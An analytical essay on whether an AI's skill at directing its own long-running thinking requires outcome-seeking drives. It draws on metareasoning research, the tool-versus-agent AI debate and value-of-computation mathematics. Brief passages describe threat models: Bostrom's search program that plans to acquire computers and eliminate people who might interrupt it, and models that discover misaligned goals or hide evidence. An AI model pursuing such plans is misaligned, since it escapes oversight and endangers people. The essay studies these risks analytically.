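# Whether directing one's own long-running thinking requires outcome-seeking drives

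## What it means to direct one's own thinking

Long-running cognition is thinking about one problem over many steps, hours or days, where later steps depend on earlier findings. A person or machine thinking this way must keep deciding what to think about next, what to drop and when to stop. Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing harm, disagree about what those decisions require. Some hold that only a system that wants results can make them well. Others hold that a system can do so without wanting anything, or that people and ordinary software can make the decisions for it. The disagreement matters because a system that wants results may pursue them in ways its users never intended.

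Suppose a mathematician spends two weeks trying to prove that a certain quantity stays small in every network of a given family. On the first day she chooses to check small networks by hand rather than attempt a general proof. The pattern holds, so she tries induction, which means assuming the result for networks of one size and deriving it for networks one point larger. For this she needs a lemma, a smaller result to use in the main proof. She has two candidates and picks the weaker, which looks easier to prove. Three days later she still cannot prove it, and she has to decide whether to give it another day or drop induction. She tries to refute the lemma instead and on day six finds a counterexample, which also refutes the stronger lemma. She writes the counterexample down in full, since any correct proof will have to account for it, and throws away twenty pages of algebra. A counting argument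 then looks promising but needs two days of calculation, and before she starts she asks what she would do with the answer. On day twelve she has a proof, though with a larger bound than she had hoped for. She spends one more day trying to improve the bound, fails, rereads the proof and stops.

### Control of thinking

Those decisions are part of controlling one's thinking, not steps in the proof. Control means deciding what to attend to, which line of inquiry to follow, how much effort to spend and when to stop. Psychologists study this as metareasoning. Ball and Richardson (2025), in *Metareasoning*, describe control as the processes that allocate attention and working memory, start new strategies and end failing ones. These processes include deciding to stop, either because the answer is good enough or because none is coming.

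Control depends on monitoring, a running estimate of how the work is going. *Meta-Reasoning* (Ackerman and Thompson, 2017) describes several such estimates. Before starting, a person judges whether the problem looks solvable. While working, they sense how right the first idea feels, and their confidence changes with each later candidate. After giving up, they may still judge that someone else could solve it. These estimates rest on cues that can mislead, and an answer that comes to mind quickly tends to feel right whether or not it is. People also lower their standards over time. They usually begin by offering only answers they feel sure of, but later settle for much less, sometimes for an answer they give a 20% chance of being correct, even when they could reply "I don't know". Deciding whether to give up matters a great deal over two weeks, but Ackerman and Thompson note that researchers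 know little about what makes people do so, partly because many laboratory tasks do not allow it.

Controlling one's thinking well is different from knowing a lot. Alan Schoenfeld's *Learning to think mathematically* (1992) draws on more than a hundred videotapes of high-school and college students working on unfamiliar problems. In roughly 60% of the attempts, the students quickly chose an approach and stuck with it whatever happened. One pair kept at a fruitless approach for the full twenty minutes and afterwards could not explain how it would have helped. Schoenfeld contrasts the students with a mathematician who had fewer of the relevant facts at hand than most of them. He spent more than half his time making sense of the problem, came up with many false leads, dropped them, and solved it. He is only one expert, though Schoenfeld regards him as fairly typical.

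Directing one's thinking also differs from planning actions in the world. When the mathematician abandons induction, she changes only her thoughts and her notes, whereas when she plans a journey to a conference, she chooses between trains by where they will take her. The distinction is not perfectly sharp. In the essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern also counts as actions the choices that a neural network can make during a computation, such as which parts of its input to work on and how long to keep computing, and sees no hard boundary between an algorithm and its surroundings. Some decisions are also of both kinds. If the mathematician books a computer cluster to check a million networks, she is directing her thinking and also taking up a machine that somebody else may need. But most of her decisions are clearly one or the other, and the dispute is about whether skill at directing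 thought can exist without any inclination to steer the world.

### Drives and how far they reach

An outcome-seeking drive is a lasting internal state that makes a system choose steps because it expects them to produce a certain result. This excludes passing impulses and routines that carry out steps in a fixed order without any prediction of the result.

Control may not need such a drive. Ackerman and Thompson compare monitoring to a thermostat, which registers the temperature and signals the furnace to start or stop. A thermostat does this without any expectations, by comparing the present temperature with one that a person has set. (Some writers use "wanting" in a looser, behavioural sense, for anything that reaches the same result despite obstacles, and in that sense even a thermostat wants a warm room.) But people, as Ackerman and Thompson describe them, estimate their chance of success.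 These estimates are about the future, and they presuppose that something counts as success. A thinker could get that standard from its own aim or from somebody else's instructions.

Aims also differ in scope, and the mathematician has several. While she works on the lemma, she wants to know whether it is true. This is an aim within thinking, because what she wants is a result of thought, such as a proof or an answer to a question.

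She also has a job to finish. Her co-author is waiting for a written proof for their joint paper, and she aims to deliver one by the end of the fortnight. This aim and her curiosity about the lemma usually lead her to do the same work, but she can satisfy one without the other. If the co-author found the theorem in an old journal on day five, the job would be over, but she might still lie awake wondering about the lemma. Or she might hand over a proof with a gap that the co-author fails to notice. The task would then count as complete, although she had not found what she was looking for.

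Finally, she would like a permanent post and to publish before a rival group does. These are aims beyond the task. They concern the world or her own future and outlast the problem she is working on. They also give her reasons to do things that solving the problem doesn't require, such as keeping quiet about a partial result that would help the rivals, or asking for more computer time than she needs so that she has some for next year.

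One way to tell a mathematician's aims apart is to ask what would end each one. Her wish to settle a lemma ends when she knows the answer, and her wish to finish the job ends when her co-author accepts the proof. Her wish for a permanent post outlasts both and will influence which problem she takes up next.

### Language models, training and scaffolds

Most of the AI systems in this dispute today rely on language models. A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, that takes in text and predicts how it continues. It writes by adding each prediction to the text and repeating the process. A chain of thought is text the model writes on the way to an answer, much as a person uses scratch paper. Developers train reasoning models to write a long chain of thought before they answer, and decisions to try another lemma or recheck a step can appear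 there in plain words.

Much of that training is reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a problem, and a person or a program gives each attempt a score, called the reward. The training procedure then adjusts the model's numbers so that whatever led to high rewards becomes more likely.

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and work that lasts for days outgrows the limit. Developers therefore use a scaffold, which is software that stores notes, splits the work, restarts the model and determines when the work is finished. Engineers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explain that a model running in a loop keeps producing material that might matter for its next step, and only some of it fits within the limit. The mathematician made this kind of selection when she kept the counterexample and threw out the algebra.

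### Selected for results, or wanting them

A model trained by reinforcement learning might drop unproductive approaches as skilfully as the mathematician does because it represents a proof as its goal and predicts that its current approach will not produce one. Or training may have strengthened a habit such as "after three failed attempts, try something else". The model would have this habit because it led to good results in the past, but would follow it without predicting results. In that case, the model would have no outcome-seeking drive, even though training selected it for good results.

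People have both habits and drives. A mathematician may check small cases first because her teachers praised the practice, without considering what it will yield. On ordinary problems, nobody could distinguish this habit from a deliberate choice. In a field where small cases mislead, she would keep checking them if she were acting from habit, but would stop once she understood the field if she were choosing steps for their results. Similarly, a model's good score on problems like those in its training is weak evidence of whether it follows habits or chooses steps for their results. Tests in which a once-useful habit becomes unhelpful are more informative.

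Selection can produce minds that want things, even though it has no mind itself. In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) gives the example of humans. Natural selection shaped them only by how well they replicated themselves, yet they developed psychological drives of their own and went on to remake much of the Earth's land surface. The example also shows that what such minds want need not be what the process selected for. It does not establish that selection for good results must produce drives, since natural selection has also produced many reflexes.

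### Inside the thinker or around it

A goal can also belong to a thinker's surroundings. In Schoenfeld's problem-solving course, students worked in small groups while he walked around the room and could ask at any moment what they were doing, why they were doing it and how it would help them. At first they had no answers. Because he kept asking, they began to prepare answers in advance, and by the end of the term the questioning had become a habit. After the course, students committed to an early idea and never let go of it in fewer than 20% of attempts. One pair gave up a first approach within minutes, abandoned a second after eight and a half minutes of heavy computation, started again and found the solution. This evidence only compares attempts before and after his own course, on problems far shorter than two weeks. Still, it suggests that control can come from another person at first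 and that the thinker can later take it over, though this took most of a semester.

A scaffold can direct a model's thinking from outside, as a teacher directs a student's. It can prompt the model every hour to check whether its approach is working, and reject an answer until a separate check has passed. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, ended its tasks too soon as it neared the limit on how much text it could take in. The engineers changed the scaffold to clear the model's working text and let it start afresh. The system's persistence then came partly from the scaffold and the people behind it, who wanted the work finished. Someone who saw only the system's steady progress toward a result might credit the model with a drive it does not have. A scaffold's designers can also make the opposite mistake, believing that all the goals are theirs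 when the model has a drive of its own.

### Tool AI

The dispute took much of its present shape in May 2012, when Holden Karnofsky published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. In it he explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he had co-founded, would not recommend donating to the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. One of his objections was that the institute assumed a powerful AI would be an agent. His counterexample was Google Maps, which considers several routes, scores each by distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. The user is free to ignore it. In his terms, a tool and an agent both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the data, but the agent then carries out the action, while the tool displays it with the reasons for it. Nothing in the tool instructs it to maximise anything, so Karnofsky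 thought it a "category error" to say that such a program wants something, and he saw no reason to expect it to deceive its users.

Karnofsky also considered the worry that a tool might need to gather data in order to score its options. He replied that it could take its data as fixed and report what further data would help. This is a reasonable answer about outside data, but it does not address how to choose which calculation to do next. The programmers of a route planner can settle in advance how it will search. Nobody can do this in the same detail for a hard theorem, where the word "calculate" covers everything the mathematician had to decide in two weeks. Karnofsky found it intuitive that intelligence consists of listing possible actions and scoring them before executing any, but said he was not highly confident of this.

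Four years earlier, Yudkowsky had objected that even an AI that only answers questions "needs goals in order to decide how to think". Karnofsky quoted the passage and found it vague, which is partly fair. Yudkowsky accepted that people could quibble over the word "goal" as long as a powerful "optimization pressure" was present. But systems built in very different ways could have such pressure, since it might come from a drive inside the system, from the training that shaped its habits, or from the people and software that manage it.

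There are two separate questions here. The first is whether a system needs an aim within its thinking to control that thinking well, or whether trained habits and outside management are enough. The second is whether a system that wants to find its proof will also come to want the task finished, and then the computers, time and freedom from interruption that would help with the next one. If good control doesn't require an aim, a tool of Karnofsky's kind could in principle work on a theorem for two weeks. If it does, but wanting the proof doesn't lead to those further wants, the system would care about its lemma and about nothing outside the proof.

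## The argument that thoughts must be chosen for their results

The case that good control of thinking requires an aim starts from a shortage of time. A hard problem suggests far more thoughts than anyone can follow up, so a solver has to choose among them. The argument concerns what it must choose by:

1. A hard problem offers far more possible thoughts than any solver can try.
2. Success therefore depends on picking fruitful ones.
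3. A thought is fruitful if it is likely to contribute to a result, such as a proof or an answer.
4. So a strong solver picks its thoughts by the results it expects from them.

People who use this argument usually also conclude that such a solver wants the result, at least within its thinking. A defender of Karnofsky's tools could accept all four statements but reject that conclusion, because a solver might choose the right thoughts out of habit.

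Choosing steps well can greatly shorten the search for a proof. Suppose a proof takes twenty steps and ten moves look plausible at each one. There are then 10<sup>20</sup> possible sequences, and a computer testing a billion every second would need more than three thousand years to try them all. If the solver can rule out eight of the ten moves at each step, about a million sequences remain, and the same computer finishes in a thousandth of a second. Good judgement is even more valuable in real problems, where nobody supplies a list of moves or says how long the proof will be.

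### Searches that manage themselves

Yudkowsky used similar reasoning in 2008 when he said that a question-answering AI needs goals to decide how to think. Almost every possible arrangement of a computer's memory is useless as an answer, so *Dreams of Friendliness* concludes that whatever produces good answers must be able to find one of the very few useful arrangements. For example, the AI has to plan what to learn. Yudkowsky also explained why people overlook this. Someone who is asked the time glances at her watch and says "7:30" without noticing that she wanted anything, although she did want to answer and had learned how to long ago. But the example can also support the other side, because telling the time takes hardly any planning. Some questions need little more than habit, so the argument has to rely on much harder questions.

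*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* quotes passages from *Superintelligence* (2014) in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes how a program might come to manage its own search. A programmer states what would count as a solution and leaves the program to find one. If the program's search methods are sophisticated enough, they may include ways of managing the search, and the machine may then seem "less like a mere tool and more like an agent". The program might begin by planning which areas to explore first, which methods and data to use, and how to spend its computing power. It needs a criterion to compare such plans, and Bostrom's example is a high enough probability of finding a solution in the time allowed. A plan that starts with acquiring more computers and eliminating people who might interrupt the search could do well by that criterion.

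Bostrom's program therefore uses two standards. One defines a solution, which for a theorem involves only mathematics. The other rates plans for searching, and it concerns a physical process, because the chance of finishing on time depends on how fast the computer runs and whether anyone turns it off. This is how a harmless question could lead to a harmful plan, but only if the program can consider such plans. A program can manage its search well without that ability. Chess programs, for example, decide how much of their remaining time to spend on each move in order to win more games, but they cannot plan to stop someone unplugging the computer, because nothing in them represents computers or people.

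### Predicting someone who thinks for two weeks

One possible way around the argument is to use a system that only makes predictions. People could ask it what a careful researcher would say after two weeks of thought and use the answer, without building anything that plans. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute), discussed this idea in 2016 with Daniel Dewey, who worked on AI risk at the funder Open Philanthropy. She began by paraphrasing her institute's director, Nate Soares. A predictor could simulate the researcher physically, but that would take far too much computation. It could instead work out what the researcher was trying to achieve and plan towards the same goal, but its builders would then need to understand how its planning worked before they could rely on it.

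Dewey thought that a learned, approximate model of the researcher would be enough. He said that a model much simpler than his brain could roughly predict most of his own behaviour. A system can learn to predict the weather without special built-in faculties for weather, and he saw no reason why planning should be different.

Taylor suggested in her answer that people plan by using some computations to decide which others are worth doing. A person quickly recognizes what kind of question they face, thinks of a strategy, follows it to some thoughts, and then quickly recognizes what to think about next. A system predicting that person faces the same choices. If the person answers a complicated mathematical question by breaking it into parts, the predictor may have to do the same, and if it picks unhelpful parts, it will need an enormous amount of hardware to get the answer right. Taylor found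 this clear for someone who thinks for two weeks but less clear for someone who thinks for a minute, since quick recognition might then be all the predictor needs. She argued that once a system can choose its thoughts well enough to predict the two-week thinker, it must plan its thinking at least as competently as the person does, though it may work quite differently.

She worried about this because a system might be excellent at planning towards objectives but only fair at working out which objective a person has. It could predict people well throughout its training and later, on an unfamiliar question, produce a skilful plan for the wrong objective. She thought a perfectly accurate predictor would be safe, but that one that was partly accurate and good at planning would be dangerous.

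Dewey replied that this was different from the original claim, which was that predicting planners requires planning faculties because the predictor has to imitate the planner. Taylor was now saying that predicting anything requires some setting of priorities. Dewey said this broader claim needed its own argument, and he was more sceptical that it made a deep theory of decision-making important. The new claim also requires much less of each system it covers, since a program that always processes the largest cloud first is setting priorities.

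Taylor agreed that many prediction tasks need only primitive planning, some of it already well understood. For example, a weather forecaster could use a neural network to choose which detailed simulations to run, and train the network by rewarding it according to how much each simulation changed the forecast's accuracy. She thought this approach would probably be enough for many applications, but did not expect it to be enough for predicting a person who does original research for more than an hour. She also accepted that a system could learn to plan without anyone understanding how, and said she was not fully convinced by the argument she was defending.

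Taylor's one-hour limit was a guess, and some of what she said about the technology is out of date. She doubted that ordinary neural networks could decide what to think about. Reasoning models now do this in writing, and they learned to do it without anyone building in a planning faculty, much as Dewey expected. But her worry does not depend on how a system learns to plan, because people can train a model to choose good lines of thought without knowing what it is choosing them for.

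### Attention, memory and time as actions

Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives the argument its widest scope, because it treats choices inside a neural network as actions. It documents many such choices that have improved performance. Translation programs improved when they could return to the important parts of a sentence. Networks with memory cells learn which earlier material to keep and which to forget. Others learn how long to compute. If developers penalise such a network only for its errors, it will spend as long as possible on every problem, so they also penalise it for each extra round of computation. The right penalty depends on the price of processors and on how much people value the answers.

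Gwern adds a short proof that an agent can always do at least as well as a tool. An agent can choose to do nothing except give its answer, which makes it a tool, or it can act when acting helps. The proof assumes that the agent has enough experience to learn when acting is useless. Even then, it shows only that more choices allow better performance, not what the system making the choices must be like. Gwern's examples suggest that this system can be very simple. The network that learns when to stop computing need not represent the price of processors or the value of an answer. Its developers weighed one against the other, and training turned their decision into a tendency to stop at about the right time.

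One of the essay's statistical examples shows how effective a simple rule can be. When a learner chooses which data to collect, the amount needed can grow with the logarithm of the required precision instead of with the precision itself. Suppose a drug is harmless below some dose and harmful above it, and a laboratory wants to locate the boundary to within a thousandth of the possible range. Testing doses at random takes about a thousand tests. Always testing the middle of the remaining range takes ten, because each result rules out half. This halving rule uses earlier results to pick a highly informative test every time, yet it is a few lines of code, and few people would say that it wants to find the dose.

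This is a clear case of choosing thoughts well without any drive to reach a result. It works because the problem has a known structure and someone has already found the best strategy for it. Nobody has a comparable strategy for finding proofs.

### Theorems and the thinking loop

Taylor returned to the subject in 2023 with an argument about consequentialism, by which she meant choosing things for their consequences. She accepted that some problems don't require it. Multiplying two large numbers, for example, only takes following a procedure that determines every step. Other problems are defined by consequences, as when a plumber's work is judged by whether the sink is fixed. Mathematicians looking for a proof of Fermat's last theorem also think about consequences, even though the rules of proof alone determine whether a proof is correct. They consider where a line of thought is likely to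 lead and what effects writing things down or talking to colleagues will have. An AI might ignore colleagues and paper, Taylor argued, but once the theorems are hard enough it will do better if it plans which thoughts are likely to be fruitful.

This version is the most useful for deciding whether an aim within thinking is necessary, because it needs no goal in the outside world. In the later discussion, Taylor suggested that hard theorems require planning over a long time but perhaps over no physical space. She also thought that such a solver might come to care about the world, but that is a separate claim. Her official definition of consequentialism was stronger than this argument needs, since it required something close to maximising a numerical score for states of part of the world. The mathematician who drops induction on day six only has to judge that another week on it would be less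 useful than a week on something else.

A 2026 account describes how such judgements might work through a "thinking loop". One part of the mind proposes a plan, another predicts its outcome, and a third evaluates that outcome. If the evaluation is unfavourable, the first part revises or replaces the plan. The account contrasts this loop with habit, using the example of a driver whose route to the doctor begins like her route to work. Her mind wanders, and she misses the exit out of habit. Habits are fast and usually right, but they fail when the goal changes and the situation looks the same.

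The loop's advantage should appear on new problems. For example, the author asks readers to cut a hole in a sheet of paper and put their whole body through it. Most people have no habit that produces the solution, but they can imagine various cuts, picture the results and discard the ones that fail. One reader replied that their first idea was to cut a big rectangular hole in an ordinary sheet, and that it worked. So some people may solve by habit even a puzzle chosen because habit shouldn't solve it, and it is hard to tell from a correct solution whether the solver used the loop.

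The mathematician uses both. Checking small networks first may be a habit, but when she asks what she would do with the answer to a two-day calculation, she is predicting an outcome and evaluating it. On the thinking-loop account, too, the proposing and predicting parts may be closely intertwined, a capable AI may have the loop only implicitly, and in very simple cases one can calculate the best plan directly, with no loop. On the same account, present AIs consist mostly of habits, though training has made their written reasoning somewhat goal-directed.

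### Where foresight is unnecessary

The claim that hard problems offer too many thoughts to try holds for any problem worth two weeks of work. But success depends less on picking fruitful thoughts in advance if the solver can recognise progress. Suppose the solver of the twenty-step proof could tell after each step whether its move was correct. It could then try all ten moves at each step and would need at most two hundred attempts, whereas a solver that found out only at the end might need 10<sup>20</sup>.

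Mathematics offers some immediate checks. A counterexample shows at once that a lemma is false, and a proof checker, a program that verifies formal proofs line by line, can certify a lemma as soon as someone proves it. But a certified lemma may not be useful. The mathematician could have proved her lemma and then found that the induction failed for another reason. Where good checks are available, they reduce the foresight a solver needs by a huge factor, but the solver still has to decide which true statements are worth proving.

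Fruitful thoughts are harder to define than they appear in the argument. If a "result" means the proof the mathematician set out to find, many good thoughts do not qualify when she has them. She may work through a strange example because it is strange, with no idea how it will bear on the theorem. If a "result" can be any gain in understanding, the example qualifies, but so does almost anything a thoughtful person might consider, and the claim that fruitful thoughts contribute to results has almost no content. On a reasonable reading between these two, fruitful thoughts tend to improve the solver's position on the problem, whether or not the solver can say how. The solver then needs some sense of what a better position is, but not a definite picture of the final proof.

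### Whether inquiry is already an aim

In *The Epistemic and the Zetetic*, Jane Friedman (2020) imagines standing outside Grand Central Station and counting the windows of the Chrysler Building, which takes an hour. During that hour she could learn a great deal about the street around her and draw endless conclusions from things she already knows, but then she would lose count. Friedman's principle for inquiry, the activity of trying to answer a question, is that if one wants to figure out the answer, one ought to take the necessary means to figuring it out. In this case the principle forbids her to form those other beliefs, although the usual rules for forming beliefs never forbid anyone to believe something on excellent evidence.

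Jane Friedman's example supports the argument about choosing thoughts, because evidence can settle what a person should believe about windows or passers-by but not which of them she should think about. Only the question she is trying to answer can settle that. Friedman holds that an aim of improving one's knowledge or understanding is central to inquiry. Her principle gives the mathematician little guidance, though, because it requires only necessary means, and hardly any single step towards a proof is necessary. The mathematician could have skipped the small cases or never tried induction. Friedman leans towards a stronger rule that requires the best means, but her argument doesn't rely on it. Her principle also concerns what people who want an answer ought to do, so it does not imply that anything that takes the right steps must want the answer.

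Philosophers disagree about whether the aim of inquiry amounts to a desire. They argue partly about wondering, which Daniel Drucker describes in *Wondering on and with Purpose* (2022) as the activity of considering different possible answers to a question. Drucker thinks a person can wonder without wanting to know the answer, because mechanisms that function to improve her knowledge guide the activity. *Wondering and Epistemic Desires* argues instead that nobody can wonder about a question without wanting at least to be in a better position on it, and it replies to counterexamples from Drucker and Jane Friedman. It accepts that someone may want to know something without ever wondering about it.

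A third possibility is that inquiry needs an intention but no particular desire. In *Intentions and Inquiry*, Daniel Friedman (2024) describes a disenchanted scientist whose employer has assigned her a question. She is not curious about it, but she designs and runs experiments to answer it, and it would be odd to deny that she is inquiring. A physicist is still inquiring over lunch, but someone who daydreams about the charges of subatomic particles, with no plan to find out more, is not inquiring in the same way. Daniel Friedman attributes the difference to the physicist's intention to answer the question. Intentions commit people to plans, lead them to work out the means and remain fairly stable over time. People can have an intention without consciously thinking about it.

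The disenchanted scientist shows that a machine could work towards answers without anything like curiosity. But her intention to answer the question is a lasting state that makes her choose experiments because she expects them to help, so it counts as an outcome-seeking drive in the sense that matters for AI safety. An AI with no feelings or curiosity, but with a stable plan to settle its question, would likewise have an aim. Drucker's account offers tool AI more support. A heart performs its function of pumping blood without representing anything. If mechanisms could guide thought in the same way, a solver could think productively about a question without any state corresponding to wanting or intending to answer it. Whether such mechanisms could guide two weeks of original research is an empirical question that arguments about the concept of wondering cannot settle.

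What would satisfy the aim also matters. Many philosophers hold that inquiry aims at knowledge, so it can end when the inquirer knows the answer. In *Inquiry Beyond Knowledge*, Beddor argues that people can know things without being absolutely certain of them, and that inquiry aims instead to make one's degrees of confidence as valuable as possible by standards such as accuracy. This fits the mathematician, who rereads her proof after she knows the theorem. But an inquirer with this aim still has something to gain until she is certain, so any reason to stop sooner has to come from elsewhere, such as other demands on her time or a co-author's deadline.

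### Choosing for a result, or shaped by results

A solver that picks fruitful thoughts may represent the result it is working toward, or it may only have habits that were selected because they led to good results. The argument shows that strong solvers have aims only if they represent results. The reasons people give for the argument, such as the huge number of possible thoughts and the gains from attention and planning, mostly show that good solvers pick their thoughts well, which habits could also explain.

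Every solver must also rely partly on habit. Nobody can know exactly what a thought will lead to without thinking it, so a mathematician has to judge where a calculation will lead from clues, such as how similar problems turned out. If she could predict the whole outcome, she would not need to do the calculation. If she reasons about the clues, she has to choose that reasoning too, so at some point she must make a judgement without further deliberation. Taylor's account of planning also ends in quick recognition at each step. The disagreement is therefore over how much a solver needs beyond habit, and whether that additional part has to represent a result.

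One way to find out is to change the result that matters and keep everything else the same. Suppose the co-author writes on day four to say that the paper now needs an example where the quantity is large instead of a proof that it stays small. The mathematician will change her plans that morning. Many of her habits will still be useful, but she will look for strange networks instead of a general pattern. The network that chooses weather simulations could not adjust like this. Training taught it to estimate how much a simulation would improve the forecast, so it does represent a result in a thin sense, but if the forecasters began to care only about hailstorms, they would have to retrain it.

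A language model that changes its approach as soon as the user changes the question passes this test, which suggests that it uses some representation of what the user asked for. But a model could use such a representation without having a drive of its own. A householder can work out how a burglar would get into her house without wanting to burgle it, by comparing windows and locks according to an aim that is not hers. She probably must at least want to answer the question. A model might have such a want too, or its training might simply have made it competently continue any problem it receives, using whatever standard of success the problem supplies. In the second case, the standard would guide every step of the work but stop affecting the model once the text was gone.

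*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* warns against assuming that a program's design settles its purpose. Karnofsky used Google Maps as an example of a tool, but Gwern notes that Google probably tests versions of it on users and keeps the changes that increase traffic to the service. Such changes could push the program towards keeping people's attention, although nobody wrote that aim into the route planner. Selection for results can thus give a system a tendency that its users don't know about. By the same reasoning, a developer cannot conclude that a model aims only to answer the question it is given just because it was trained only on questions.

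Even a solver that does evaluate outcomes may judge them by something other than the result its trainers intended. The account of the thinking loop gives the example of people who know heroin would be intensely rewarding but feel no pull towards it. It attributes this to the part of the brain that evaluates plans, which learned from experience and has no experience of heroin. An evaluator trained on proofs might likewise learn to favour tidy arguments or familiar methods. It would usually favour correct proofs as well, so the difference would matter only when it preferred an incorrect argument to a correct one. Daniel Friedman's discussion of a detective called Morse illustrates how to look for such differences. Morse investigates a murder he committed himself, and for a while he does just what an honest detective would do. When he gets close to evidence that would expose him, he hides it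 instead of collecting it.

A solver may also switch from habitual to goal-directed thinking. *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* expects that future language models able to do most of the mental work people do would make this switch as a result of reasoning about their own goals. It notes that the same switch dramatically changes behaviour in people and animals. If so, a model that works from habit on an hour-long task might not do so throughout a task lasting several days, because it is more likely to meet a situation its habits do not cover and to ask itself what it is trying to achieve.

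How often that happens depends on how far a solver can rely on learned estimates before it has to work out the value of a thought itself. Taylor's weather network estimates one version of that value, the improvement in a forecast from one more simulation. Decision theorists and computer scientists have a general definition, called the value of computation, which lets one calculate how much computation it takes to estimate that value.

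## What the mathematics of deciding what to compute requires

A calculation, like a blood test, can be worth doing if its result might change what is done next. Decision theorists worked out how to value such information in the 1960s. According to *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012), Matheson applied the idea to computation in 1968, and I. J. Good independently proposed using it to control a chess program's search. Around 1990 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed it into a general method called rational metareasoning, which treats choosing a step of thinking as a decision, just like choosing an action in the world. The method defines exactly what choosing thoughts for their results could mean, so it can help show how much of that choosing has to happen inside the solver.

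### The value of one computation

Suppose a solver has to pick one of several answers and can think before it does. Its beliefs now are *b*, and a computation *c* would change them to *b*′. The value of the computation is then

VOC(*c*, *b*) = E[ max<sub>*a*</sub> U(*a* | *b*′) ] − max<sub>*a*</sub> U(*a* | *b*) − cost(*c*)

Here U(*a* | *b*) is how good the solver expects answer *a* to be, given its beliefs, and E is an average over the possible results of the computation. The value is how good the best answer will probably look after the computation, minus how good the best answer looks now, minus the cost. Russell's *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (2013), which dates from 1990, gives a control rule under which a game program keeps running the computation with the highest net value until no computation has a positive net value, then makes the move that looks best.

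Russell and Wefald set out the theory in their 1991 book *Do the Right Thing*. Liu's (1999) summary in *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3* lists two reasons not to compute. The lost time may outweigh the gain, or the result may be unable to change what the solver does. A fascinating fact has no value by the second test if the solver would give the same answer either way. The mathematician applied this test when she asked what she would do with the answer to a two-day calculation.

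The formula's weakness is that it scores each computation as if the solver had to answer immediately afterwards, which Russell and Wefald called the single-step assumption. Calculating the full value of a computation instead means assuming that the solver goes on thinking in the best possible way, and subtracting a penalty for all the steps that follow. Many papers give the one-step formula under the general name, though the two can lead to opposite decisions.

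### A conjecture that takes two steps

Suppose a solver can give a safe answer worth 0.6 or a bold answer worth 1 if a conjecture is true and 0 if it is false. The conjecture has a 0.5 probability of being true. Two steps of thought would settle it, each reducing the payoff by 0.05, but the first step alone gives no evidence about whether it is true. That step might restate the conjecture in a form that the second can test.

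Without any thought, the bold answer is worth 0.5 on average and the safe one 0.6, so the solver gives the safe one. A one-step controller evaluates taking the first step and then answering. The solver would still give the safe answer, so the step's value is just its deduction, −0.05, and the controller stops. A two-step controller evaluates both steps together. Half the time the conjecture will prove true and the bold answer will be worth 1. Otherwise the solver will give the safe answer and get 0.6. The average is 0.8, or 0.7 after deducting 0.1 for the two steps. This is more than the 0.6 from answering immediately, so the controller continues.

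Many steps in research are like the first one. Formulating a lemma or choosing notation rarely changes anyone's mind about whether a theorem is true. Conitzer and Sandholm point out in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* that many ordinary algorithms also begin with a set-up phase during which their answers do not improve.

Russell and Wefald called the single-step assumption "untenable in general" in the abstract of *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989), yet their program for the board game Othello used it and soundly beat a standard search program that scored positions the same way. In a small tournament the following year, Russell's improved version won six games out of eight against a standard program that searched six moves deep, and it examined only about 76,000 positions compared with its opponent's 4.6 million. One-step control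 can therefore work very well where single steps are informative, which is more often true of scoring a board position than of setting up a lemma.

Hay and colleagues proved that whenever a one-step controller would go on thinking, an optimal controller would too. So if a one-step controller stops at the wrong time, it always stops too early. This happens because changing a decision often takes more than one computation. Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017) add in *Learning to select computations* that one-step control is optimal when each further computation improves the decision by less than the one before. They illustrate the failure with an emergency manager facing an approaching tornado. One simulation may not make her confident enough not to evacuate a city, but two or three might.

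### Thinking as a sequence of decisions

The remedy is to value whole courses of thinking. Hay and colleagues model one as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of choices that follow one another. The solver's state consists of the results it has obtained so far. In each state it can stop and answer, or it can pay a cost *c* for another computation, whose result takes it to a new state *s*′. The value of a state is the better of these options:

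V(*s*) = max{ value of the best answer now, max over computations of E[V(*s*′)] − *c* }

One can solve this by working backwards. Once the conjecture is settled, the solver's answer is worth 0.8 on average. Halfway there, taking the second step is worth 0.8 − 0.05 = 0.75 and stopping is worth only 0.6, so the second step is worth taking. At the start, taking the first step is worth 0.75 − 0.05 = 0.70, which is also more than the 0.6 from stopping. The solver learns nothing about the conjecture from the first step, but moves from a state worth 0.70 to one worth 0.75. This rise in value gives an exact meaning to the idea that a fruitful thought improves the solver's position.

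The theory also limits how long thinking is worthwhile. Hay and colleagues proved that the average number of computations an optimal solver performs is at most the value of perfect information divided by the penalty for each step. If the solver could learn whether the conjecture was true without computing, its prospects would rise from 0.6 to 0.8, so perfect information is worth 0.2. Dividing by the penalty of 0.05 gives a limit of four steps, so a conjecture that took five would not be worth settling.

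This limit applies to the average, and in some problems a single run has no fixed limit. One example compares an option that succeeds half the time with another whose success rate is either one third or two thirds. Simulated trials of the uncertain option help to show which rate is correct. But successes and failures may keep cancelling out, and each time they do, the solver is back where it began and has the same reason to continue. It can end up doing more computation than the decision was worth. Someone watching might take this for stubbornness or a love of the question, although the solver is only repeating the same calculation.

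### Why exact calculation is out of reach

A controller that looks only two steps ahead would fail on a conjecture that takes three steps to settle. Settling it would bring 0.8 − 0.15 = 0.65, which is better than 0.6, but the controller's calculation would include only the penalty for two steps and no gain. Looking further ahead soon becomes impossible because the possible courses of thinking multiply with each step, like the possible sequences of moves in a proof.

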